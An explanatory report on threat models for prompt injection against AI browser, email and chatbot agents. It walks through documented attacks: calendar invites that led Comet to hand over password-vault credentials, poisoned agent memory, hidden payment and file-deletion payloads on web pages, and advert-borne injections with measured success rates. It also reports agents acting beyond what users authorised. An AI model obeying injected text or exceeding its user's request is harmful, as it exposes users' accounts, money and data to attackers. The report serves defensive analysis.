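# Threat models for prompt injection against browser agents, email agents and chatbots

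## What prompt injection is and what a threat model must specify

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The attacker places text where the model will read it, and the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of those from its user or developer. This text, known as the payload, may be in a web page, an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. The potential harm depends on what the software lets the model do. An assistant that only writes answers can mislead its user, while one that can open the user's accounts and send messages can also give the attacker access to them.

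A threat model specifies who attacks a system, what they know and can do, what they want, and which people and components the designer trusts. Without one, a claim that an assistant "resists prompt injection" is hard to interpret, since the assistant might resist injections in a stranger's email but not in a colleague's.

### One stream of text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on all the text before it, which is called the context. In an assistant, several parties write parts of the context. The developer supplies a system prompt, which sets out the assistant's job and rules, and the user adds a request. If the request is to summarise unread mail, the model outputs a call to a tool, a function that lets it act outside the conversation. The surrounding software fetches the messages, adds them to the context and runs the model again.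 The context now holds the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email in a single sequence. *ARGUS* (2026), a paper on defending agents, lists other ways text can enter the context: stored memories, installed skills (files that teach an agent a procedure), tool descriptions and messages from other agents.

Developers use role tags to mark text as system, user or tool output, and they train the model to obey the system and the user and to treat tool output only as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models internally distinguish text by these tags. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. Then they took 200 real conversations and tagged the users' messages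 as tool output. In four models, the probes still rated this text 76 to 88% "user" and never more than 20% "tool", so how the text sounded affected the ratings more than its tag did. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, the attack worked 2% of the time when the injected command scored lowest as user text and 70% of the time when it scored highest. The probed models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

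So the tag is a hint that a model has learned to follow to some degree, and researchers measure that degree. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defined the separation between instructions and data and gave a way to estimate it. Its test set, as described in *ASIDE* (2025), has 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The experimenter inserts an unrelated instruction into either the instruction part or the data part, and a model scores well if it follows the inserted instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part. *ASIDE* itself is an attempt to build the separation into the model's architecture.

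### The name, and where the SQL comparison fails

In September 2022 the programmer Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained instructions to do so. The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection", after an older flaw in websites called SQL injection. A Twitter user had already used the phrase in May 2022.

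Programs query databases in a language called SQL. If a program builds a query by inserting a visitor's username directly into a command, a visitor can enter a fragment of SQL instead of a name and make the database delete a table. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the username separately, so the database never interprets the username as a command. Willison hoped that model providers would offer something similar, with one slot for instructions and another for data. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. In April 2023 he added a note to the original post saying that separate slots looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

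Prompt injection and SQL injection both arise when software joins trusted and untrusted text. But a database handles commands and values separately, while a model only predicts the next token. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a complete fix. In the post's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it. No mechanism guarantees that the model will treat the sentence as part of the CV rather than as an instruction.

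A second difference, which may matter more in the long run, is that a username never needs to change what a query does, whereas an email often should change what an assistant does. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. Whether the refund is proper depends on whether that statement is true. An assistant that the email could not influence would be safe, but it would also ignore a genuine approval. They argue, informally, that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without blocking some legitimate requests, because an attacker can falsely assert whatever fact would make an action proper. This argument applies only where the assistant cannot check the fact, for example by looking up the approval in the finance system.

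They also ran a test with 4,200 pairs of emails. The two emails in each pair differed in one clause, which in one version claimed an authority the user had never granted. Two Meta classifiers built to detect prompt injection scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Meta's LLaMA-3.3-70B model replied to 54.0% of the emails with the false claim and 49.8% of those without it, although the user had authorised only reading. Most of the failure therefore came from the model exceeding the user's request, and the false claim added about four percentage points.

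### Direct and indirect injection

In Willison's early examples, users attacked somebody else's product. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) considered attacks in which someone other than the user writes the malicious text, and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for*. In direct injection, the attacker types the payload into the assistant, while in indirect injection, the assistant reads the payload in content it processes while working, such as a web page, an email or a tool's response. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) makes the same distinction. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the user can be an innocent party in the indirect form.

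Greshake and colleagues sorted the delivery routes into four groups:

- passive, where the attacker publishes the text and waits for an assistant to retrieve it;
- active, where the attacker sends it, typically by email;
- user-driven, where the attacker tricks the victim into pasting it;
- hidden, where the attacker conceals it, for instance in an image.

The delivery categories can overlap. A hidden payload still has to be delivered by some route, and a payload that the user pastes in arrives as the user's own input, even though the user is the victim. The paper that proposed these categories also lists six kinds of harm: information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) still uses its delivery categories.

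Their evidence was a set of proofs of concept. They built mock assistants with search, email, an address book and memory, and they ran Microsoft's Bing Chat on pages they had prepared locally. In one Bing session, a user asked about tomorrow's weather, and the chatbot got the user to reveal their name and profession and urged them to open a link. The payload stated only the goal, and the model generated the persuasive messages. In a mock email client, a payload copied itself to the user's contacts, and in a mock assistant with memory, a payload came back after a reset. GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, was harder to attack because injections were much less effective inside larger programs.

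Later work has confirmed the indirect form in products that people use. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes six documented attacks on real systems. In one, a public issue report on the code-hosting site GitHub led an agent to copy material from private repositories into public view. In another, a document about Albert Einstein added a lasting rule to the memory of Microsoft 365 Copilot. In August 2026, the security firm Zenity presented more than 20 security issues across browser agents and extensions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity, according to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*.

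These attacks were carried out by researchers, and there is less evidence about what criminals do. Google searched the public web for known injection patterns and found mostly pranks, experiments and attempts to manipulate search rankings, though a summary on daily.dev reports that malicious cases grew 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from. OpenAI has also conceded that the attacks are unlikely ever to disappear, according to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*.

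### Neighbouring attacks

In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker and tries to get past the safety rules built into a model. Willison (2024) complained that people kept calling this prompt injection, a term he reserves for attacks that depend on joining trusted and untrusted text, as quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. By his criterion, coaxing a bare model into giving forbidden advice is jailbreaking but not prompt injection. Others use the term more loosely. Google's post gives a user jailbreaking a chatbot as its example of direct injection, and Ye and colleagues count user messages that impersonate a higher authority. Two success rates for "direct injection" may therefore measure different kinds of attack.

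Data poisoning happens earlier than prompt injection, when an attacker corrupts the text a developer uses to train a model. Training on that text alters the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, so the damage is present wherever the model is used. Prompt injection does not change the weights. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) separates payloads in weights or training data from those that act during a session or persist in an agent's memory. The Copilot attack is often called memory poisoning, which can be confused with data poisoning, but it belongs with prompt injection because the planted rule works by re-entering the context.

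Ordinary phishing deceives a person into clicking or paying, whereas prompt injection steers the model, and the person may see nothing unusual. An attack can combine the two. For example, Greshake and colleagues had Bing Chat tell its user about a free gift card that required "verifying" an account.

### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it on their behalf. The term is older than prompt injection but describes the same underlying situation. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* describes an example. Zenity's researchers sent a calendar invitation containing a payload, and the user asked Comet, an AI browser, to handle the appointment. Comet opened the user's password vault in 1Password, where the user was logged in, and sent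 credentials to the attacker. The attack needed no conventional software flaw because Comet was already authorized to open the vault.

Engineers can usually repair a classical confused deputy by making the program check on whose behalf it is acting. A language model cannot make that check reliably, and David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises designers to assume that an injection could do as much harm as giving the attacker direct use of the assistant's tools.

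### The questions a threat model must answer

Whether a payload is an attack depends on its context. Chang and colleagues imagine a document containing a sentence that asks the reader to send the finished report to a given address. The sentence is content to report if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user has told the agent to carry out the document's instructions. In another of their examples, an email asks for details of a planned stock-market listing, which could be routine from a colleague and an attack from anyone else. They classify each injection together with the user's task and the system's rules, and a threat model needs to cover all three. The table lists seven questions, with answers for the attack on Comet.

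| Question | What the answer covers | The Comet attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the attacker? | A stranger, an insider, a website's owner, or the user | Anyone able to send the victim an invitation |
| What access do they have? | Where they can place text, and how often | One calendar entry |
| What do they know? | The product, its defences, the victim's habits | The researchers had extracted Comet's system prompt |
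| What do they want? | Data, an action, a false answer, disruption | Passwords, then control of the whole account |
| Which assets are in reach? | Secrets, access rights, the power to run tools | Local files and a logged-in password vault |
| Whom does the system trust? | Whose text may direct the assistant, and which components work as designed | The user and both companies are honest |
| What must the victim do? | Actions, settings, approvals | Ask Comet to handle the invitation while the vault is accessible |

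A threat model should specify whether the assistant trusts its own memory as well as whether it trusts incoming text. Suppose a designer stops text from outside senders from triggering sensitive actions. Chang and colleagues point out that an attacker can instead write a payload that tells the assistant to save a rule in its memory. In a later session, the assistant may treat that rule as trusted guidance, and the restriction on outside text no longer applies to it.

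### Three kinds of product

A browser agent reads web pages and may click, type and navigate using its user's existing logins. Current examples include Comet, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Chrome with Gemini and Anthropic's Claude extension. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI is retiring its own browser, Atlas. Anyone who can publish text on a page the agent visits can get that text into the agent's input.

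An email agent reads a mailbox and may search, draft, send or delete messages. An attacker needs only the victim's address to reach the agent, and the mailbox holds private correspondence and can be used to send it elsewhere. In a consumer survey by Menlo, cited in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, 36% of respondents had given an agent access to their email and 33% to their web browser.

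A chatbot is a general conversational assistant. In its simplest form it receives only the developer's text and the user's, so an outsider must persuade the user to paste the payload. Web search, file upload, memory and connected accounts each give an attacker another way to deliver it. According to Chu, each design decision that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot also gives attackers more to exploit.

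### Two hard cases

An honest review can change a browser agent's action without being a prompt injection. *ARGUS* writes the agent's next action as *a* = π(*q*, *C*), where *q* is the user's request, *C* is the context and π is the agent's way of choosing. An adversary adds a payload to one item in *C*, and the attack succeeds if the next action is no longer equivalent, for the task, to the one the agent would have taken without the payload. Now suppose a user asks the agent to find a good kettle, and it recommends one after reading a persuasive, honest review. The review may have changed the agent's action too, but it is evidence rather than an injection, because the user's request called for that influence and the user's instructions still govern the choice.

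A false review is harder to classify. Under the narrow definition, it is ordinary deception of the kind that might fool a human shopper, because no instruction has replaced the user's. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian would include false claims that make an improper action look proper, so a threat model has to state whether it covers them. Ye and colleagues raise the open question of whether an enthusiastic product page might make the model itself more enthusiastic and so more likely to recommend a purchase. The model would then be neither following an instruction nor weighing evidence, and the definition does not make clear whether this counts as prompt injection.

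Suppose a web page says "AI assistants should cite this source". The sentence is an instruction addressed to the model, and its author stands to gain if the model follows it. If the user asked for a summary of that page, the assistant should cite it anyway, so the sentence changes nothing. If the user asked for the best evidence on a medical question and the assistant cites the page because of the sentence, it has followed the publisher's instruction instead of the user's standard, which makes this a mild prompt injection. It could also be hard to catch. Chang and colleagues note that an attack that alters only content and leaves the user's task intact gets past checks on the agent's actions and checks on whether it finished the task. They label attacks by intended effect and report the outcome separately, so their labels can also cover a page whose instruction no assistant obeys.

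Whoever plants an injection counts as an attacker, whatever their motive. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* mentions instructors who hide odd instructions in white text in their assignments to catch students who hand the work to a chatbot. Many people would side with the instructor, but the instructor is still the attacker in the threat model of the student's chatbot.

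## Who the attackers are and what they want

Anyone able to send the victim a calendar invitation could have carried out the attack on Comet. Many other people can reach an assistant without contacting its user, by writing something it will read. The table sorts attackers by their relation to the victim.

| Attacker | Relation to the victim | Usual aim |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger with an address | Can send the victim an email, invitation or shared document | Private data, or use of the victim's accounts |
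| Publisher or commenter | Writes a page, or adds a comment or bug report to a site the victim trusts | Anything from a prank to theft |
| Advertiser | Buys space on pages the victim visits, or submits an advert for an AI system to check | Sales, or approval of a fraudulent advert |
| Marketplace seller | Writes a listing that the victim's agent compares with others | A purchase |
| Business seeking recommendations | Publishes pages about itself that assistants summarise | Favourable answers to many users |
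| Criminal | Sets a trap for any agent with something worth taking | Credentials or money |
| Spy | Picks one organisation and studies it first | Confidential information |

One person can fit several rows. A criminal may buy an advertisement, and a spy may start with an email.

People also have a motive to attack an AI system that assesses them. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the job applicant as the attacker. The applicant controls every detail of the PDF and knows that employers often screen applications automatically, but cannot see or query the employer's system. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* describes similar behaviour by academics and a litigant. In July 2025, reporters found papers by researchers at 14 institutions with hidden text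 telling AI reviewers to be positive. One author said the text was a trap for reviewers secretly using AI. Zhicheng Lin, who identified 18 such manuscripts, rejected that defence because a trap would tell the AI not to review the paper, rather than ask it for praise. A year later, a man suing a surgery group in Connecticut hid a message to AI models in a court filing, and the court sanctioned him.

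### Whom a threat model trusts

Threat models usually assume that the model's provider, the website's owner and the user are honest. In the position paper *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) trust providers and site owners because attacking their own users would damage their reputations. The attackers in their model are third parties to the site, such as commenters, reviewers, advertisers, sellers and forum users. They assume that the user gives the agent a harmless task.

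Reputation gives a bank or a large shop a reason not to attack visiting AI agents, but some websites have no reputation to lose. In mid-2026 the security firm Zscaler reported on a site whose owner was the attacker. The site posed as the home of a Python library, a package of reusable code. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, the owner had packed the site with search terms to raise its ranking and had hidden instructions in it telling AI agents to pay a "license fee" in cryptocurrency.

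Owners of ordinary sites plant injections too. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found that site operators had written 80.6% of the injections in a large sample of the public web. Contributors of hosted material such as job adverts had written 17.6%, and people leaving comments 1.8%. The third parties in Piet and colleagues' model therefore account for under a fifth of those injections. The operators' most common targets were crawlers and scrapers, which collect web pages in bulk, and most of their injections were not aimed at their own visitors. Injections were also rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains, which fits the argument about reputation.

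Even an honest provider can leak what its customers send it. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* describes how researchers led by HD Moore of the security firm Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing fake passwords and keys between July and November 2026. Outsiders then tried to use fake credentials that had passed through at least three of the providers. In the worst case, they stole a couple of hundred keys to Amazon's cloud service, tested some within hours and made tens of thousands of requests with them. Attackers with this access don't need prompt injection, because they can read the prompts directly.

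Attackers also plant malicious skills, which are add-ons that users install for their agents. The security firm ESET examined 900,000 skills in public repositories, and the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories*. An agent may treat an installed skill as guidance from its user, so a malicious skill gives the attacker a more trusted position than a web page would.

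Whether to trust the user depends on who owns the assets. The user of a browser agent normally owns the accounts at risk and has little reason to attack them. But a customer using a company's public support chatbot might want another customer's records or a refund they are not owed.

### Hijacking the agent and manipulating the outcome

Piet and colleagues distinguish two ways an attacker may interfere with an agent's task. In control-flow hijacking, the attacker makes the agent abandon the task and do something else, such as signing in to the user's bank and wiring money away. In outcome manipulation, the agent continues the task, but the attacker changes the result. In their example, a user wants a watch from a well-known brand, and a dishonest seller uses an injection to make the agent buy a copy from a less reputable brand.

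They compare hijacking to running arbitrary code inside a program. Outcome manipulation is closer to changing one of the program's values, which can send the program down an existing branch but cannot add a new one. In their proposed design, the agent commits to a program before it reads any web content. This would stop hijacking, but untrusted text could still influence which watch the agent buys.

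Outcome manipulation is also harder to notice afterwards. A bank transfer would stand out in a shopping agent's log, but if the user asked for a watch and the agent bought one, somebody would have to compare the product with the request to find the problem. The loss per victim may be small, but a seller can leave the same listing up for every agent that visits.

The paper does not count false or misleading content as an attack if it would equally deceive a person or an ordinary program. Suppose the user asks for the best noise-cancelling headphones under $200. A review of a $2,000 pair that instructs the model to ignore the budget is an attack, because it makes the model bypass the user's request. Positive reviews planted on the second-best pair in the price range do not count as an attack, because they could also fool a human shopper.

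That rule would exclude most of the CVs that Zhang and colleagues count as prompt injection. More than 90% of the injections they detected contained no explicit instruction and consisted of hidden data, such as lists of skills in invisible text. A recruiter cannot be misled by text they cannot see, but an old-fashioned keyword filter can. Under the narrower definition, which requires an instruction that displaces the user's, hiding such data would be a form of cheating that predates language models.

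### Five goals

Attackers' goals fall into five groups: theft, unauthorised action, deception of the user, disruption and lasting influence. Researchers have found live examples of each.

Theft means taking information such as passwords, private messages or a company's contact list. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, the security firm Forcepoint published ten payloads from the public web in April 2026. One contained a request for the agent to provide a secret API key, a kind of password that programs use.

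An attacker who wants an unauthorised action cares more about what the victim's agent can do than about the victim's data. Another of Forcepoint's payloads supplied a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and instructions for completing the payment. A third was meant to make a coding assistant delete files. The payment attack can work only if the agent has a payment method, and the deletion attack only if it can run commands, so the same page may harm only some visitors.

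Some attackers want the assistant to mislead its user. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a site that impersonated a popular betting brand and presented itself to AI systems as the only trusted source. A spa in Costa Rica used hidden text to demand positive reviews. Attackers also try to deceive AI systems that protect other people. In December 2025, Unit 42 found a scam advert for "military glasses" with 24 separate injection attempts on its page, all meant to make an AI advert checker approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this working on a deployed checker.

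Some attackers want to disrupt the assistant, either by making it useless or by wasting its operator's money. Google found a site that lured AI readers to a second page that streamed endless text. The motive is often defensive, since a publisher who objects to automated copying may be satisfied with breaking the tool that does it.

Some attackers want influence that outlasts the current session, usually through the assistant's memory. According to Search Engine Journal, Microsoft found 31 companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant mentions of themselves in assistants' memories. The attacker may gain little at first, but more each time the assistant uses what it has stored.

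### Injections found on the public web

The most detailed count comes from Khodayari and colleagues. They processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which gave them 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They searched these pages for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and got 27,860 matches. Many were tutorials or news articles about prompt injection, so they grouped similar matches and reviewed them by hand, keeping only text that functioned as an instruction to a machine. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

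To analyze what the injections were for, the study added 3,312 more from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for servers. One injection can have several objectives, so the counts in the table add up to more than the total of 15,387 injections.

| Objective | Injections | What the text typically asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption or degradation | 8,894 | Random numbers, nonsense or endless output |
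| Protection of content | 4,093 | No reuse of personal details or copyrighted text |
| Detection of AI bots | 3,096 | A telltale word in a form or application |
| Unclear | 2,632 | A different task, with no evident purpose |
| Reputation | 1,521 | Promotion, citation or favourable reviews |
| Data theft | 13 | The system prompt or other secrets |

The methods varied much less than the aims. About 99% of the injections directly told the model to drop its task, and 43% added language typical of jailbreaks. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of all cases. The 99% figure partly reflects the search method, since searching for phrases from known attacks will mostly turn up text that resembles those attacks.

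Around 87% of the injections were invisible to a person viewing the page. About half were in HTTP headers, which a server sends before the page itself and browsers do not display. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65% already contained an injection then.

Google's scan covered several monthly editions of the same archive, each with two to three billion pages. Its researchers used Gemini to judge whether each suspicious passage fitted the surrounding document, and checked the results by hand. They saw few attempts at data theft. These were simple, and one was evidently a site author's experiment. The more advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025 were largely absent.

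The 32% rise applies only to the malicious category, which covers data theft and destruction. Google published the percentage without the counts, so the rise could be a handful of pages or several hundred. It also compares only two months, November and February, which is weak evidence of a trend. Still, Google's researchers expect attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, because agents have become more valuable targets and attackers can now automate more of their work.

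Unit 42 describes a more serious threat. In its detection data, the most common intent was irrelevant output, at 28.6%, followed by data destruction at 14.2% and getting past AI moderation at 9.5%. The findings differ partly because a security company's detections are not a random sample of the web, and partly because Unit 42 grades severity by what the attacker would achieve if the payload worked. One of its "critical" cases is a one-line comment on a web page containing a command for the agent to delete its database. Google's researchers found comparable commands to delete a user's files, but considered them unlikely to succeed and thought most of the people who wrote them were experimenting or joking.

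The security firms' lists may also overlap. Unit 42 describes a $5,000 PayPal payload and a Stripe donation link hidden in a page's metadata. Forcepoint reports a PayPal payload for the same amount and, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), a Stripe donation link also hidden in metadata. These are probably the same pages, so adding the two lists would overstate the number of cases.

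A later study, *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), examined the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 edition. Nearly 8,000 sites sent a header meant for AI systems, but almost all of these headers only pointed to another resource, such as a file describing the site. Thirty sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those sites sent pranks. One header that urged agents to run a command came from a research project's honeypot, a decoy set up to observe agents (ilsoftware.it, *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI senza mostrarli*). A second scan by Andrews's company, Signals Corps, looked at llms.txt files, which websites publish for AI systems to read, and found two injection attempts among 113,457 sites. Neither scan covered the text of ordinary pages, so they do not show whether injections have become more or less common since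 October 2025.

### Pranks, marketing and the attacks a crawl would miss

These findings support an argument that the threat is overstated. Most injections that researchers find are jokes, self-promotion or attempts to keep crawlers away. Of the 15,387 injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected, 13 were aimed at data theft. When they asked 13 models to summarise a sample of the pages, the models followed the injected text in 81 of 5,200 runs.

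Even the criminals seem to have earned little. When Zscaler gave an agent payment tools and let it read the fake Python site, 4 of the 26 models it tried made the payment. But the attacker's wallet had received no payments of the amount the site requested, according to SC Media. Zscaler also linked the same person to ten code repositories connected with similar websites, so this was more than a single experiment. The requested sums were between one and five dollars, and Zscaler suspects the attacker kept them small to stay within agents' spending limits.

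Targeted attacks would not appear in a web crawl. Common Crawl does not include a malicious email sent to one finance department or a document shared inside a company, and it leaves out pages behind a login and most social media. A site could also show its payload only to AI agents and serve the crawler a clean page. Andrews found that 139 sites already send a header recording whether they have classified the visitor as an AI bot, which is the first step towards doing this. The searches also relied on known English phrases, which a careful attacker has good reason to avoid, so they would miss unfamiliar wording, other languages and text inside images.

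CVs offer a partial test of this reply, because applicants know that software may read their CVs and they stand to gain if it rates them highly. Zhang and colleagues examined 196,682 CVs collected by the recruitment company hireEZ and found hidden injections in about 1% of them. Fewer than a tenth of these contained instructions, so injections in the strict sense appeared in fewer than about one CV in 1,000. Even if the true rate were several times lower, it would still be far above the rate of one page in 124,000 found on the web. This suggests that web crawls understate how often people try injection when they have a particular reader and something specific to gain. It does not show that theft by email is common, since asking for an interview is much less risky than stealing a password.

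There is less evidence of organised crime. Forcepoint's researchers think shared templates across several domains suggest organised tooling, though neither they nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Khodayari and colleagues found even more template reuse but no sign of coordination. The most common template they found is a request for random numbers, and people copying a joke from one another could explain its spread just as well as coordination could.

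Criminals are at least discussing prompt injection. The security company Bitsight tracked 16 underground forums from February to August 2026 and found that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting models to tools) rose by 67%, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026). That figure combines all three topics, so the increase for prompt injection alone could be larger or smaller. Much of the talk may also be about using agents to carry out attacks, since the same article describes a seller offering an autonomous hacking agent that runs on stolen keys.

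The crawls are good evidence that an agent browsing ordinary pages will not regularly encounter skilled attempts at theft. They provide almost no evidence about attacks on chosen victims, which crawlers would miss whether they were rare or common. Mail providers and AI companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how many injections they detect in private mailboxes and connected accounts, and how many succeed. Until they do, the designer of a tool that only summarises public pages can reasonably plan for nonsense and self-promotion, but the designer of an agent with access to a company's finances has to allow for targeted attacks.

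## What access and knowledge an attacker needs

An attacker with a motive still has to get text in front of the right assistant and have it work there. That takes four things:

- a place to put the payload, such as a message, a web page or a product review;
- delivery, so that the payload enters the model's context;
- enough knowledge of the assistant to write a payload that works on it;
- the victim's part, which covers anything the user must do or must have set up beforehand.

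An attacker who plants a payload on a web page can't be sure that an agent will read it, because the agent may never open the page, or may open it and miss the payload. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) explains that some browser agents read a page's underlying code, others look at screenshots, and some do both. An instruction written inside an image reaches only agents that look at images.

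Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, needed to get their attack in front of an agent without exposing real users to it. They invented a refrigerator with a name nobody would search for by accident, built a website for it, got Google to index the site and wrote Reddit posts that an agent looking for the refrigerator would find. A real attacker would have to get similar posts in front of people searching for ordinary things, and the experiment did not test how hard that is.

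Chu describes an attacker by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. The position may be external (able only to place content where the agent might find it), semi-trusted (a legitimate user with limited access) or in the supply chain (able to tamper with the models, tools or frameworks that make up the agent). The goal may be to steal data, change what the agent does or stop it from working, which roughly correspond to breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Persistence describes whether the attack is a single interaction or a campaign over many sessions. These four axes leave out what the victim must do, although an attack is much harder to carry out if it requires the user to install something.

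### Seven positions

Chu's external position includes both a person with an email address and the owner of a popular website. The table divides the positions more finely and ranks them by how much the attacker controls, from least to most.

| Position | What the attacker controls | Cost | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending an email | The text of one message | The victim's address | One mailbox per message |
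| Posting a comment | Text or images on someone else's page | Usually a free account | Every agent that reads the page |
| Buying an advertisement | A slot on other people's pages | The price of the advert, and getting it past any checks | Visitors to many sites, sometimes a chosen audience |
| Owning a page | Everything on the page, including its code | A domain, hosting and a way to attract agents | Agents that arrive by search or link |
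| Compromising a trusted page | Code or content under a trusted name | A flaw in the site or in one of its suppliers | The site's existing visitors |
| Supplying a tool or connector | The tool's description, output and often its code | Building something people will install | Everyone who connects it |
| Running an extension | Code inside the victim's browser | Persuading people to install it | Everyone who installs it |

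An attacker with more control does not always succeed more often. Li and colleagues tested Anthropic's Computer Use agent with a website that asked for a credit card number. The agent gave away private details in all 10 trials when a Reddit post sent it to the site, but the attack failed in all 10 trials when the researchers gave it the site's address directly. They conclude that agents trust established platforms. But the post also told the agent to go to the site and complete the request there, so that instruction may have mattered as much as Reddit's name.

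An attacker can target a browser agent just by posting content on a page it reads. Shapira and colleagues assume an attacker who can post comments, reviews or adverts but cannot run code or take over the user's session. They tried nine kinds of payload on four agents, including OpenAI's Operator, and report success rates of 80 to 100%. Willison, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, quotes a warning from the browser company Brave that a logged-in user could lose money or private data by asking an AI browser to summarise a Reddit post.

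A malicious advertiser can have more influence over an AI agent than over a human visitor. Websites often show adverts in iframes, which are pages embedded in other pages, and the same-origin policy stops an advert's code from reading or changing the page around it. *SPIDES* (2026), a paper on controlling the flow of information in browser agents, notes that these agents observe whole pages with limited information about each element, so the advert's words and the site's words end up in the same context. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) notes that some outside content appears directly in the site's own document, so distrusting everything in an iframe would not be enough. It adds that an attacker may control only a promotional note that an honest company's script displays.

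An attacker who owns a page controls everything on it. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) assumes that site owners are honest, on the grounds that a malicious page can do harm just by loading, no matter what protects the agent. This assumption makes a guarantee possible, but it excludes attackers like the owner of the fake Python site that Zscaler found.

An attacker who gets code into a trusted page also benefits from the site's reputation, and may not have to break into the site to do so. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) considers the advertising and analytics scripts that a site loads from other companies. Browsers treat these scripts as part of the site. If the site offers tools to visiting agents through a standard called WebMCP, a malicious script can register its own tools and try to remove the genuine ones.

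*What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) distinguishes attackers who write content that an agent reads from those who build its components, such as skills, plugins and connectors. A component's author can plant instructions in its description but may not need to, because the agent will send data to the component anyway. Chu lists a real incident in which a connector for the email service Postmark leaked messages by blind copy. Stores for these components do little checking. According to *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), agent skills have no mandatory review, code signing or sandbox, and 26.1% contain vulnerabilities, compared with 5 to 8% of browser extensions. The figures for skills and extensions come from separate studies, and a vulnerable skill is not necessarily malicious.

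Malicious extensions have reached browsers despite store review. Zargarov's *AiFrame* traced 30 Chrome extensions posing as AI assistants to a single operation. The extensions had more than 260,000 users, and the Chrome Web Store had featured several of them. Two more fake assistants, with about 900,000 users between them, copied people's chatbot conversations every 30 minutes, according to TechRadar's *This new malware campaign is stealing chat logs via Chrome extensions*.

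### What an advertisement can do

*DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tested the advertiser's position using a framework of the same name, which wraps around an existing test environment for agents. The experimenter chooses which part of the environment the attacker controls, selects an attack and defines what counts as success. The framework then inserts the attacker's content as the agent works.

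In the web tests, the users and websites were honest, and the attacker bought a banner, a pop-up or both. Each advert contained text hidden from people but visible to an agent reading the page. The attack succeeded if the agent opened an address the attacker had chosen, which a real attacker could use to collect data. The agents worked on 114 tasks on a copy of Reddit and 192 on a shopping site. The table gives the attack success rates without any added defence.

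| Site and advert | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum, banner | 80.7% | 48.2% | 60.5% |
| Forum, pop-up | 97.4% | 94.7% | 88.5% |
| Forum, both | 98.2% | 94.7% | 96.4% |
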